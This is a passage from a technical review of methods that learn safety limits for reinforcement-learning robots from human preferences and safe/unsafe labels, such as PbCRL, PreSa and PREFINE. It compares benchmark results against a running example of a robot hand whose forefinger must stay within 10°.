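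Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, adding the margin always gives an unsafe attempt a higher learned cost. The proof treats each cost as a separate number that only the safety labels affect. In practice, a network shares its parameters across all attempts and must also fit the comparisons, so the proof shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

The margin doesn't show which unsafe attempts are worst. In the example, it would raise the learned cost of throw 4 because the throw is unsafe, not because its true cost is 90. Throw 4 would need a learned cost of 37 to bring the average up to the threshold of 20, and 77 to match the true average of 30. The margin works more like a correction for a scale that reads too low, so it has to be the right size.

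Tests with different margins support this. Goal is a simulated task in which a small robot drives to a target while avoiding hazards and fragile vases, with a cost threshold of 20. Without a margin, the finished policy had a true cost of 28.1 and a reward of 24.6. Margins of 0.1, 1 and 2 reduced the cost to 27.5, 18.5 and 16.5, and the reward fell to 22.5 with the largest margin. In effect, the engineer now has to guess the margin instead of how far to lower the threshold. When Li and colleagues lowered the threshold for the version without a margin, the cost fell, but the balance of reward and safety was worse.

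The second change rewards the cost network for spreading out its outputs. It subtracts from the training loss a small multiple of the variance of the learned costs, divided by the entropy of the preference labels (a measure of how unpredictable they are). If all throws have nearly the same learned cost, the policy gets little indication of how to change. On Goal, removing this term left the final cost nearly unchanged, at 18.4 against 18.5, but halfway through training the cost was 24.8 instead of 18.4, and the final reward was about 12% lower. The reward is also sensitive to the term's weight, and dropped to 6.5 at ten times the chosen value.

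The third change recalibrates the margin while the policy is training. The cost network first learns from 18,000 queries about earlier attempts, then from another 2,000 about attempts by the current policy. The program compares the share of new attempts labeled unsafe with the share whose learned cost is above 0. If 30% are labeled unsafe but only 20% have a learned cost above 0, the network is underestimating the risk and the margin needs to change. Leaving out this online stage raised the true cost on Goal from 18.5 to 22.7, slightly over the threshold.

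The recalibration checks how often violations happen but not how severe they are. In the four-throw example, the labels and the learned costs both put one throw in four over the limit, so the program would leave the margin unchanged even though the learned average is 13 too low. Detecting that error would require some measure of how bad throw 4 was, which yes-or-no labels don't provide.

### How well the learned limits held

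Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with RLSF and with a plain version that learns its cost as Safe RLHF does, without a margin. They also trained a policy on the true cost as a benchmark. The table gives the true cost of each finished policy, with its task reward in brackets:

| Task (threshold) | True cost known | PbCRL | Plain version | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
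| Push (35) | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
| Button (40) | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |
| HalfCheetah (5) | 4.8 (2,619) | 4.7 (2,367) | 5.6 (2,494) | 3.3 (2,084) |
| Walker2d (5) | 4.9 (3,057) | 4.6 (2,659) | 4.9 (2,807) | 3.7 (2,415) |
| Humanoid (5) | 5.0 (5,876) | 4.9 (5,247) | 5.9 (5,948) | 4.1 (4,816) |

PbCRL stayed within the threshold on all six tasks. The plain version exceeded it by 20% to 35% on the three tasks with obstacles. On Goal, the plain version's average learned cost was 0.12, almost exactly at the limit of 0, while its true cost was 27. So the problem was the learned cost rather than the training that used it.

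Better classification would not have prevented this. On Button, the plain version's policy went over the threshold by more than 10, even though its cost network classified 82% of attempts correctly, against 80% for PbCRL. Testing a learned cost only by how often it agrees with the labels could therefore miss the problem.

The evidence for the margin is much weaker on the speed-limit tasks. On Walker2d, the plain version stayed under the threshold and earned more reward than PbCRL. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, it exceeded the threshold by less than 1, while its cost varied by about 2 between runs. A limit on a single joint is more like a speed limit than an obstacle course, because one sensor reading is enough to determine whether the robot is violating it. The plain version might therefore work well enough on the finger, but this would need to be tested.

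RLSF performed poorly in this test, particularly on Goal, where it lost three quarters of the reward because it overestimated the cost. Its learned cost was about 90 when the true cost was 8. Chirra and colleagues had predicted such overestimation for long segments, and this test used much longer segments than the one-step segments they had used on the same task. In their own test, with a threshold of 40, RLSF had a cost of 35.1 and a reward of 24.7, close to the 26.2 achieved with the true cost.

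All these labels came from a program that compared each attempt's true total cost with the threshold. On Goal, an attempt with 15 collisions counted as safe and one with 25 counted as unsafe. No person watching a 1,000-step video would reliably tell the two apart, and a technician judging finger strain has no such count to use. Kazantzidis's labellers needed 7.9 seconds per query for short clips. At that rate, 20,000 queries would take 44 hours, and longer videos would take far more time. The earlier attempts used to train the cost network also came from a policy trained with a known cost, which a project that needs to learn its cost would not have.

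The method assumes that all labels are correct. Li and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect the learned costs, but not how they affect the policies trained on those costs. On Goal, they measured the distance between the learned and true cost distributions, where lower is better. The distance was 16.8 for PbCRL with clean labels and 42.7 for the plain version. With 10% of the labels wrong, PbCRL's distance rose to 36.8, and with 30% wrong it was slightly worse than the plain version. On a highway driving task, the two were about equal at every noise level up to 10%.

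Three of the six robot tasks limit speed and three involve obstacles, but none limits a joint angle. The other tests covered highway driving and a small language model. With the language model, PbCRL did somewhat better than Safe RLHF on harmlessness and about as well on helpfulness.

### Inferring the angle itself

All these methods use a neural network for the cost, so an operator who asked "what is the limit?" would get no answer in degrees. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, assume that the engineer knows the form of the limit but not its value. For the finger, the form might be

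penalty = w whenever the joint is more than ϑ away from neutral

and the program has to infer the angle ϑ and the weight w. It also infers a yes-or-no variable for whether the limit exists at all. The method assumes that the task reward is known.

A person sorts recorded attempts into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, instead of comparing them in pairs. Every attempt in a better group then counts as preferred to every attempt in a worse one, so 100 good and 100 bad throws yield 10,000 comparisons. The program starts with a random guess at the unknowns, changes one of them slightly, and checks how well the new guess explains the comparisons. It keeps any change that improves the fit and occasionally keeps one that makes it worse, with a probability that depends on how much worse. Over many rounds, the guesses it keeps show which values are plausible. The search never requires training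 a new policy, which is the slow part of most methods that infer constraints.

Papadimitriou and Brown also use margins, to record how much worse one group is than another. They change the Bradley–Terry formula to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B − m))

where the scores are averages per step and m is the margin between the two groups. With m = 2, a difference of 3 between the scores gives a probability of only 73% instead of 95%, so fitting keeps pushing the groups apart. PbCRL's margin works the same way, but it separates unsafe attempts from the limit, and every unsafe attempt gets the same margin.

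The size of each margin depends on the person's judgment. They might say that the gap between "bad" and "very bad" is about four times the gap between "good" and "bad". The program tries several sets of margins and keeps the one whose fitted scores have gaps in roughly that ratio. This information was missing for throw 4. If a technician puts that throw in its own group and says it was ten times as bad as an ordinary violation, the program can use that ratio to place it far from the others.

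In a simulated navigation task, two forbidden regions carried penalties of 10 and 100. Without margins, the method correctly found which two features were constraints but underestimated how much worse the second region was. Adding margins improved the estimates considerably. A similar test with a simulated robot arm used penalties of 20 and 100. The ratios between the groups came from the true rewards, so these tests don't show how well people can judge those ratios.

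The test closest to a joint limit used HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each had an invisible boundary on its track, at position 8 for HalfCheetah and 10 for Ant, with a penalty for every step beyond it. From 100 good and 100 bad attempts, the program inferred the boundary's position with a mean squared error of 0.073 for HalfCheetah and 0.20 for Ant, or typical errors of about 0.3 and 0.45. An earlier method that learns from demonstrations took six to seven times as long and had mean squared errors of 69.7 and 103.4, which means it placed the boundary near the robot's starting point. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the earlier method, which received 200 attempts as good examples even though some of them crossed the boundary.

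A boundary on a track and a limit on a joint have the same mathematical form, so the method should carry over to the finger with little change. Its accuracy would depend on the throws. If the good throws all peak below 9° and the bad ones all peak above 14°, any limit in between fits the data about equally well. A Bayesian method would spread its plausible guesses across that whole range, so the operator could see the uncertainty, choose 9° to be safe, and ask the technician to sort some throws that peak at 11° or 12°. A single network trained on the same data would put the boundary somewhere in the gap without showing that uncertainty.

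The result is still a penalty with a finite weight, so enough task reward could outweigh it. But once the operator has an estimate of the angle, an engineer can write it into an ordinary cost function with a threshold.

### Asking for the reason

When a technician sorts throws into good and bad, the labels don't record what was wrong with the bad ones. If the technician rejected some throws for a bent finger and others for squeezing the ball too hard, the program has to work out from the data which feature mattered in each throw, or ask the technician.

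Kazantzidis and colleagues, whose safety-first labels for a racing car appeared earlier, extended their method to cover several reasons for a preference. They added potholes and other cars to the track. The person picks the better clip and names the most serious problem in either one, choosing from a collision, a pothole, driving on grass and a default for everything else. Each reason has a weight between 0.5 and 1, which becomes the target probability for the preferred clip. If one clip shows the car on the grass and also hitting another car, the collision alone determines the weight.

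Naming a reason took little time. The average query took 9.1 seconds with all the reasons available, compared with 7.9 seconds when grass was the only safety concern. But the harder task needed about 1,500 answers instead of 500.

Small changes in the weights changed the car's priorities. On a track where potholes were the only added hazard, the car almost never left the road when grass had a weight of 1 and potholes 0.95, but it hit more potholes. With the weights reversed, it kept a safe distance from potholes even when that meant driving on the grass. Changing one weight can also affect other kinds of violation. When Kazantzidis and colleagues lowered the weight on collisions from 1 to 0.98, the car also hit more potholes, because other cars kept pushing it into them. On a hand, lowering the weight on grip force could similarly lead to more joint-limit violations, if a harder squeeze pushes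 the finger outwards.

A technician who names the finger as the reason for preferring throw A tells the program that the finger mattered, but not the angle at which it started to matter. Technicians also can't give the finger as a reason if they don't notice it.

The two labellers also answered more reliably about clear safety problems than about matters of taste. They disagreed on about 23% of the pairs in which both clips were safe, compared with 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip. They both skipped 172 of the 600 queries, partly because the clips came from a learned simulator that sometimes produced garbled images. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest catching mistakes by training several reward models on answers known to be correct, then asking the person to look again whenever a new answer differs too much from the models' predictions. In a preliminary test, this easily caught obvious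 oversights.

The method puts everything into a single reward model, so it has no separate cost or threshold, and the weights only set priorities. But in the original version, with one safety concern, labellers already say whether each clip is safe, which Safe RLHF needs to set the zero point of its cost. A team could also use the stated reasons to sort the comparisons, training the cost network on those about the finger and the reward network on those about the ball. It could therefore collect the data for both models in the same labelling session.

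## Can a policy be trained directly on task preferences and safety labels?

A learned cost can rank every throw correctly and still get the average cost wrong, and this error affects the policy trained on it. *Direct preference training* uses the same kinds of data, task preferences and safety labels, to adjust the policy's action probabilities without first learning a reward or a cost.

### How action probabilities can replace a reward

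The idea comes from language models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), start from the usual goal of preference learning, which is to maximise

expected reward − β × (distance from the reference policy)

The *reference policy* is the frozen starting policy, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence again measures the distance. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the new policy near the old one. This problem has an exact solution:

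best probability = reference probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

where Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a policy chooses between two throws from the same starting position, one with the forefinger tucked in and one with it spread wide. The reference policy picks the wide throw 80% of the time, people value the tucked throw 1 point more, and β is 1.

| | Tucked | Wide |
|---|---|---|
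| Reference probability | 20% | 80% |
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Best probability | 40% | 60% |
| log(best / reference) | 0.70 | −0.30 |

The numbers in the last row are both 0.30 lower than the rewards, so the difference between them is still exactly 1. The same holds in general, because rearranging the solution gives

reward = β × log(best probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so the term with Z cancels. That is convenient, because Z is expensive to compute for a large model. The program can therefore use the log-ratio of the policy it is training as the score:

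P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log-ratio of A − log-ratio of B))

Direct training fits the recorded choices, as reward fitting does, but it adjusts the policy instead of a reward model. Each update makes the preferred option more likely and the rejected one less likely.

### From answers to movements

Z cancels only if both options start from the same state, as two chatbot responses to one prompt do. Two segments of robot behaviour usually start from different states. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gets around this by assuming that people judge a segment by how each action compares with the best one available at that moment, rather than by the segment's total reward. An action's *advantage* measures this comparison as the future reward expected after taking the action, minus the future reward expected from behaving optimally in the same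 state.

Suppose a robot is rewarded only for catching a ball, and two short clips both end before the catch. The hand moves towards the ball in one clip and away from it in the other. Both clips earn zero reward, so a model based on total reward predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, though most people would surely choose the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that a model based on advantages predicted real people's choices better than one based on total reward.

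Hejna and colleagues also give the policy a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. With that bonus, the advantage has a simple form:

advantage = α × log(best policy's probability of the action)

where α sets the size of the bonus. There is no Z left over, because the probabilities in each state already add up to 1. A segment's score is the sum of these terms over its steps, with later steps discounted, and the loss is

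−log [ e^(preferred score) / (e^(preferred score) + e^(rejected score)) ]

Replacing the bonus for variety with a penalty for deviating from a reference policy turns the log-probability into a log-ratio. DPO is then the special case in which both segments in each comparison are one step long and start in the same state.

When each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL beat other methods, including one that learns a reward first, on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks. With camera images the results were closer, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and needed less than a quarter of the parameters. Tests with 100 or 500 real human preferences gave mixed results. CPL did clearly better on one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and clearly worse on one for a two-legged walker.

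### Movements that nobody compared

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons. With limited data, many policies fit equally well. In their example, a policy chooses among three actions, but people have compared only the first two and liked them equally. A policy that chooses each of those two half the time has the same loss as one that chooses each of them 10% of the time and the third action 80% of the time. If technicians compared only throws with the finger at 3° and 6°, a policy that usually throws with it at 18° could match their answers perfectly.

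The problem can be worse with a common type of robot policy, in which the network outputs a single target command and the log-probability of a recorded command is minus its squared distance from that target. Suppose the command is an angle for the finger, and people preferred 5° to 8°:

| Policy's target | Squared distance to 5° | Squared distance to 8° | Lead of 5° over 8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0 | 9 | 9 |
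| 0° | 25 | 64 | 39 |
| −15° | 400 | 529 | 129 |

The loss keeps falling as the target moves away from 8°, even after the target passes the preferred 5° and leaves the allowed range on the other side. A reference policy doesn't stop this, because it shifts every lead in the last column by the same amount. Other comparisons in the dataset usually pull the target back, but only if they include throws on that side.

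Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's score by a factor between 0 and 1, which favours policies that stay close to recorded actions. With a factor of 0.5, the best target in this example is 2°.

### Safety labels as a constraint

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) extends CPL with a safety constraint. Its method, PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment), learns from pairs of recorded segments. For each pair, a person gives a task preference and labels each segment safe or unsafe. Unlike Safe RLHF, PreSa doesn't also require the person to judge which segment is less safe.

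PreSa first trains a reference policy to imitate all the recorded segments. It then scores each segment by how much more likely the new policy makes it:

score = sum over steps of β × log(policy's probability / reference probability)

Subtracting the average score of all the segments gives a utility u, and the model predicts labels from it:

P(safe label) = 1 / (1 + e^−u)

A segment therefore counts as safe if training has made it more likely than average, and as unsafe if training has made it less likely. The training problem is

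minimise the CPL loss on the task preferences, subject to average probability of the correct label ≥ δ

where the designer picks δ. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint.

Suppose a technician prefers throw B to throw A for its accuracy, but labels A safe and B unsafe because of the finger. The preference makes the movements in B more likely, and the label makes them less likely. If the average probability of a correct label is 0.7 and δ is 0.9, the multiplier rises, giving the label more influence, until the average reaches 0.9.

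PreSa also gives safe and unsafe segments different weights, because a dataset may contain far more of one kind. In the BallRun task, only about 4,000 of the 20,000 segments were safe under the strictest threshold. Removing these weights raised the average cost on four tasks from 0.29 to 3.72 times the threshold.

### The DSRL benchmark and normalised cost

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa using only recorded data. The data came from DSRL, a benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They built it by training policies under many cost thresholds and recording over 75,000 attempts. The benchmark's 38 simulated tasks cover steering around obstacles, obeying speed limits, running or circling, and driving, but none of them limits a joint angle.

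DSRL uses *normalised cost* to compare results across tasks. This is the total cost of an attempt divided by the threshold, with a tiny constant added to both to avoid division by zero. A policy counts as safe if its average normalised cost is at most 1. Normalised reward runs from 0, for the lowest total reward recorded on the task, to 1, for the highest.

A program labeled 10,000 pairs of segments per task. It marked the segment with more reward as preferred, and marked a segment as safe if its cost was within its share of the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 20 for a 640-step attempt, it is 2 for a 64-step segment. For the finger, a "safe" segment could therefore include two steps outside the limit.

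Gong and colleagues trained policies for three thresholds with three random seeds each, then averaged the results, which can hide a violation. On DroneCircle, in which a drone flies in circles, PreSa's average normalised cost of 0.72 counts as safe. At thresholds of 10, 20 and 40, however, the normalised costs were 1.34, 0.55 and 0.29, so the policy failed the strictest threshold. Multiplying each by its threshold gives actual costs of about 13, 11 and 12, so tightening the threshold had almost no effect on the drone.

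### How safe the trained policies were

Gong and colleagues mainly compare PreSa with a version of Safe RLHF adapted to robot control. On ten representative Safety Gym tasks, they report an average normalised cost of 0.78 and a reward of 0.22 for PreSa, compared with 1.5 and 0.24 for the adapted Safe RLHF. The ten costs listed for PreSa average 0.89, so 0.78 may be an error. PreSa was unsafe on three of the ten tasks, with costs of 1.87 on CarButton1, 1.27 on CarButton2 and 1.96 on SwimmerVelocity.

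The results for all 21 Safety Gym tasks are less favourable. PreSa's average cost was 1.23, which is above the limit but lower than the Safe RLHF version's 1.7. Its reward was also lower, at 0.25 compared with 0.32. It was unsafe on six tasks. The ten representative tasks exclude the two with its worst costs, Hopper (5.89) and HalfCheetah (4.11), both of which have speed limits.

The next table separates the speed-limit tasks from the other Safety Gym tasks. It also includes a much simpler method that imitates the segments labelled safe and ignores the task preferences.

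| Normalised cost | Imitating safe segments | Safe RLHF version | PreSa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, 16 navigation tasks | 1.50 | 1.94 | 0.85 |
| Safety Gym, 5 speed-limit tasks | 0.82 | 0.88 | 2.45 |
| Running and circling, 8 tasks | 2.11 | 1.49 | 0.81 |
| Driving, 9 tasks | 0.17 | 1.25 | 0.51 |

PreSa did best at navigation and at running and circling, but worst on the speed-limit tasks, where simple imitation was much safer and earned similar reward. The finger's limit is more like a speed limit, so although five tasks are too few to settle the question, an engineer should try imitating the safe throws before PreSa.

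The recorded data did contain enough information to learn the speed limits. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used DSRL with the true cost of every step. Its method, FOCAL, estimates whether the robot can still avoid every future violation from each state. Training increases reward in states where the robot can and reduces the violation in the rest. With a threshold of 10, stricter than any used for PreSa on these tasks, FOCAL earned rewards of 0.83 on Hopper and 0.95 on HalfCheetah, with no violations on either.

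FOCAL also stayed within its threshold on the three tasks from the representative set that PreSa failed, though it made almost no progress on the two CarButton tasks. For a joint with an angle sensor, the true costs are already in the log, so an operator with recorded throws can use a method like FOCAL and use people's judgements only for the ball. Keswani and colleagues point out that DSRL measures average cost over an attempt, so these results don't show that a limit held at every moment.

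### Choosing δ and collecting labels

Raising δ generally makes PreSa safer. On DroneCircle, raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the normalised cost from 2.21 to 0.72, while the reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54. On BallRun, the cost fell from 1.94 to 0.09, but the reward also fell, from 0.35 to 0.19. The effect isn't always gradual. On DroneRun, the cost was still 2.63 at δ = 0.85 and then dropped to 0.33 at 0.95. An engineer would have trouble predicting this jump from the labels alone.

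Gong and colleagues describe PreSa as robust to its other settings, but some small changes had large effects. Reducing β from 1 to 0.75 raised BallRun's cost from 0.09 to 2.67, and reducing it to 0.5 brought the cost back to 0.09. A team can find and avoid such settings by measuring the true cost, but if it relies on labels because it can't measure the cost, people would need to check each trained policy.

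PreSa's cost was nearly as low with 2,000 labelled pairs as with the full 10,000. Averaged over the eight running and circling tasks, it was 2.01 with 100 pairs, 1.09 with 500, 0.84 with 2,000 and 0.81 with the full set. At the pace of Kazantzidis's labellers, 2,000 pairs would take about four and a half hours to label.

Random mistakes in the safety labels weaken the limit gradually. The cost on DroneCircle rose from 0.72 to 0.92 with 10% of the labels flipped, and to 1.2 with 20% flipped.

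Gong and colleagues got worse results when they discarded every pair in which the preferred segment was unsafe, including pairs in which both segments were, even though those preferences reward bad behaviour. The average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77 and the reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05. Apparently a good throw with a bent finger still contains useful information about throwing, and the policy can learn from the safety labels not to bend the finger.

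### Separate labels or one overall judgement

Gong and colleagues also ran a study with human labels in a driving simulator. The car had to cross an intersection in one task and make a U-turn in the other, both as quickly as possible without a collision. People gave task preferences, safety labels and overall preferences for pairs of recorded drives. They gave each kind of answer in a separate session, with the drives in a new order, so that one answer would be less likely to influence another.

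PreSa learned from the task preferences and safety labels, and CPL learned from the overall preferences. People then judged drives by the trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. Task completion is relative to PreSa:

| Method | Labels | Safe drives, intersection | Safe drives, U-turn | Average | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | Separate | 87% | 83% | 85% | 1.00 |
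| CPL | Overall preference | 80% | 73% | 77% | 0.91 |
| Safe RLHF version | Separate | 70% | 55% | 63% | 0.87 |

The result favours asking about the task and safety separately, but the study is small. It evaluated 10 drives per method across three seeds. Even if that means 10 drives per seed on each task, each average covers only 60 drives. PreSa's lead over CPL is then about five safe drives, which could easily be due to chance. Its lead over the Safe RLHF version is larger, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

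The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of separate safety labels, because PreSa receives two safety labels for every pair in addition to a preference and has a constraint that CPL lacks. A test of that effect would have to give both methods the same amount of feedback. Even PreSa's policy drove unsafely about one time in seven, which would be a high failure rate for a finger that must stay within 10°.

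### What δ guarantees

The value of δ sets only how well, on average, the policy's probabilities must classify the recorded segments, so a δ of 0.95 does not mean that the robot will be safe 95% of the time. With δ = 0.9, the policy can meet the constraint by classifying nine segments in ten almost perfectly and getting the tenth completely wrong, even if the tenth is the one in which the finger hits its stop.

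A policy can also classify segments correctly and still often choose unsafe actions. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to choose a safe or an unsafe action at every step, and half the recorded segments contain 64 safe actions while the other half contain 64 unsafe ones. Training then raises the probability of a safe action from 50% to only 52.5%. Over 64 steps, the log-ratios add up to 3.1 for a safe segment and −3.3 for an unsafe one. With β = 1 and no discounting, which are PreSa's settings for DroneCircle, each segment gets the correct label with a probability of 96%. The policy therefore satisfies δ = 0.95 even though it chooses the unsafe action 47.5% of the time.

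An unsafe label also doesn't show which way the finger should move. If the recorded commands hold the finger at 15°, a policy can make that segment less likely by aiming for either 12° or 18°. Both targets are 3° away, so they lower the segment's probability equally under the squared-distance formula. The policy can learn to aim for 12° rather than 18° only from other recorded segments, such as ones in which the finger returns to its range.

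Gong and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the average classification score on the dataset and the average on new segments. One part of the bound shrinks as the dataset grows and is about 0.01 for 20,000 segments at 95% confidence. The other part depends on how flexible the policy network is. They conclude that a policy that is safe by this measure on the recorded data will very probably remain safe when deployed.

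That conclusion doesn't follow, because the proof assumes that the new segments come from the same source as the recorded ones. After training, the robot follows a new policy, which can take it into states that are rare or missing in the data. For example, a hand that has learned to throw harder may swing its forefinger out faster than in any recorded throw. Even on familiar segments, the bound applies to the classification score, not the joint angle.

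In the experiments, δ and cost were only loosely connected. With δ at 0.95, the normalised cost ranged from 0 on CarRun to 3.78 on AntCircle, in which a four-legged robot runs in circles. The operator therefore has to run the trained policy and read the joint sensor to find out how often a finger exceeds 10°.

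## Can a working policy be taught a limit afterwards?

A limit may be needed only after a policy has been trained. Suppose the hand already throws and catches well when a technician finds a worn tendon and asks that the forefinger stay within 10° from now on. Training a new policy would take time and might require a reward function or simulator that the operator doesn't have, so an engineer would rather adjust the old one. But the adjusted policy might no longer throw well. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) reports that policies often lost abilities they started with when they were simply trained further. Techniques that preserve the old behaviour reduced this forgetting, including on a sequence of robot tasks.

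### How PREFINE adjusts a policy

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) adapts DPO to this problem. The method starts with a working policy and trains it on recordings of 100 safe, high-reward trajectories and 20 unsafe ones, without running the robot. Each trajectory is labelled safe or unsafe, so nobody has to compare pairs. In the experiments, a program with access to the true cost assigned these labels.

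DPO needs two actions from the same state, which recordings rarely contain. PREFINE therefore makes up the missing half of each comparison. At every state in a recording, it samples an action from the policy as it currently stands. If the recording is safe, the method counts the recorded action as better and the sampled one as worse. If the recording is unsafe, it does the reverse. For each comparison the program computes

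lead = log(new / reference probability of the better action) − log(new / reference probability of the worse action)

and then minimises

loss on a safe recording = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^−(β × lead)) ] − λ × log(new probability of the recorded action)

loss on an unsafe recording = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^−(β × lead)) ]

The reference policy is the working policy. The weight β sets how strongly the comparisons affect the policy being trained. The weight λ sets the strength of the imitation term, which makes that policy more likely to reproduce the actions in the safe recordings.

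Verma and colleagues chose λ = 1.6 and β = 0.05 for the speed-limit and navigation tasks, and 1.0 and 0.2 for running and circling. With the first pair, PREFINE is closer to plain imitation of safe behaviour than one would expect from its formula. When training begins, the new policy equals the reference, so the lead is 0 and a comparison acts on the recorded action with a strength of β/2, or 0.025. A safe recorded action therefore gets a total pull of 1.625, while an unsafe one gets a push of 0.025 in the other direction, which is 65 times weaker. The push can still matter later, because the pulls largely cancel out once the policy matches the safe recordings.

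For the finger, the 100 safe throws may be the hardest part to obtain. The safe examples in the experiments came from DSRL's mixture of policies. A hand whose only policy spreads the finger to 18° on nearly every throw would produce plenty of unsafe recordings but hardly any safe ones. The engineer might need a second policy, or a person guiding the hand, to produce the safe throws.

### What the imitation term protects

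As in CPL, the comparisons alone don't constrain the probability of other actions, so training on them can destroy the skill it is supposed to refine. Suppose the policy gives a safe command and a sampled alternative a probability of 20% each. If training lowers the first to 10% and the second to 2%, the lead rises from 0 to 1.6 and the comparison counts as better satisfied. But 28 percentage points have moved to other commands, which may have nothing to do with throwing. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) documents this effect in language models and traces it to pairs of similar answers. There, probability can move from preferred answers to answers with the opposite meaning. PREFINE is likely to create such pairs, since a policy that has started to imitate the safe recordings will sample actions close to them.

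The imitation term prevents this. In the example, the drop from 20% to 10% raises the imitation term by 1.11 when λ is 1.6, while the larger lead lowers the comparison loss by only 0.04 when β is 0.05. Verma and colleagues took this combination of losses from work on language models. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives the combination by training a policy against a deliberately pessimistic reward model, so that the policy gains nothing from behaviour that looks good only because there is little data on it.

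When Verma and colleagues removed the imitation term, the cost fell further, but the task return dropped sharply within the first 10,000 of 500,000 training steps. (They write that it collapsed "below 88%", which could mean to 88% of its starting value or by 88%.) Walker2d showed a milder form of the same trade-off, with a low λ giving fewer violations and less reward. A high β made the problem worse. In DPO a larger β is supposed to keep the policy nearer the reference, but here it also strengthens the first updates, which probably explains why the policies unlearned their task so quickly.

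The term's formula contains the actions in the safe recordings, not those of the reference policy, even though Verma and colleagues call it an anchor to that policy. The term can therefore preserve only as much skill as those recordings show. In BallRun, the safe recordings had an average return of 276, compared with 1,022 for the unsafe ones, and the policy lost more of its reward on that task than on any other.

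### How much skill survived

The working policies in the experiments imitated high-reward recordings regardless of cost, so they were good at their tasks but very unsafe. The table compares them with the adjusted policies, averaged over three cost thresholds, and orders the tasks by the share of reward kept after adjustment. All costs are normalised.

| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Share kept | Cost before | Cost after |
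|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 100% | 8.04 | 0.13 |
| CarRun | 0.99 | 0.93 | 94% | 1.89 | 0.38 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.99 | 0.86 | 87% | 8.01 | 0.15 |
| CarGoal | 0.44 | 0.38 | 86% | 3.69 | 0.30 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 0.93 | 0.75 | 81% | 9.81 | 0.03 |
| BallCircle | 0.89 | 0.71 | 80% | 3.73 | 0.35 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.93 | 0.66 | 71% | 8.24 | 0.33 |
| DroneRun | 0.84 | 0.57 | 68% | 6.77 | 0.42 |
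| SwimmerVelocity | 0.94 | 0.62 | 66% | 6.34 | 0.36 |
| PointGoal | 0.64 | 0.40 | 63% | 2.82 | 0.24 |
| CarCircle | 0.97 | 0.54 | 56% | 4.58 | 1.23 |
| BallRun | 0.95 | 0.41 | 43% | 3.88 | 0.41 |

Safety cost fell by at least 73% on every task, and only CarCircle stayed above its cost limit. The five speed-limit tasks, on which PreSa had done worst, all ended far below theirs.

The table doesn't support Verma and colleagues' other claim, that the policies retain expert-level performance. The policy kept all its reward on AntVelocity, but it lost more than a quarter on half of the tasks, and the average loss was about 26%. Some loss is unavoidable on the speed-limit tasks, because part of the original reward came from breaking the limit. On Hopper, though, FOCAL earned 0.83 with no violations by learning from the true costs, so much of the drop from 0.93 to 0.66 was probably avoidable.

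Simple imitation is again competitive. On the five running and circling tasks, a policy trained only to copy the safe recordings had an average reward of 0.64 and a cost of 0.59, against 0.63 and 0.56 for PREFINE. On CarCircle, it earned more reward than PREFINE at slightly lower cost. PREFINE looks far better on the speed-limit tasks, with an average cost of 0.20 against 4.3 for imitation. But the 4.3 is odd, because the safe recordings were within the limit, and copying safe segments kept the average cost on five speed-limit tasks at 0.82 in tests by Gong and colleagues. Perhaps 100 recordings were too few to copy accurately.

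The missing experiment would start from the working policy and apply only the imitation term. Without it, we can't tell how much of PREFINE's advantage comes from the comparisons and how much from a good starting point. The test should be quick to run, since PREFINE itself trains in about an hour and a half.

### A sampled action that nobody checks

PREFINE never checks whether the sampled action is worse or better than the recorded one. If a safe recording has the finger at 5° and the policy samples 4°, the method still treats 4° as the worse action. On safe recordings, the assumption that the sampled action is worse becomes less accurate as training succeeds, because a policy that has learned the limit mostly samples safe actions.

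Verma and colleagues measured how often the safety labels were mismatched during the first 200,000 training steps. The share of mismatched comparisons fell from about 70% to 62% on HalfCheetah and from 54% to 38% on Walker2d. They interpret the decline as a sign that the comparisons become more coherent, but concede that the imitation term reduces the noise without removing it. They also tried taking the second action from the nearest state in the opposite set of recordings, where one existed, but the final shares were higher, at about 75% and 60%.

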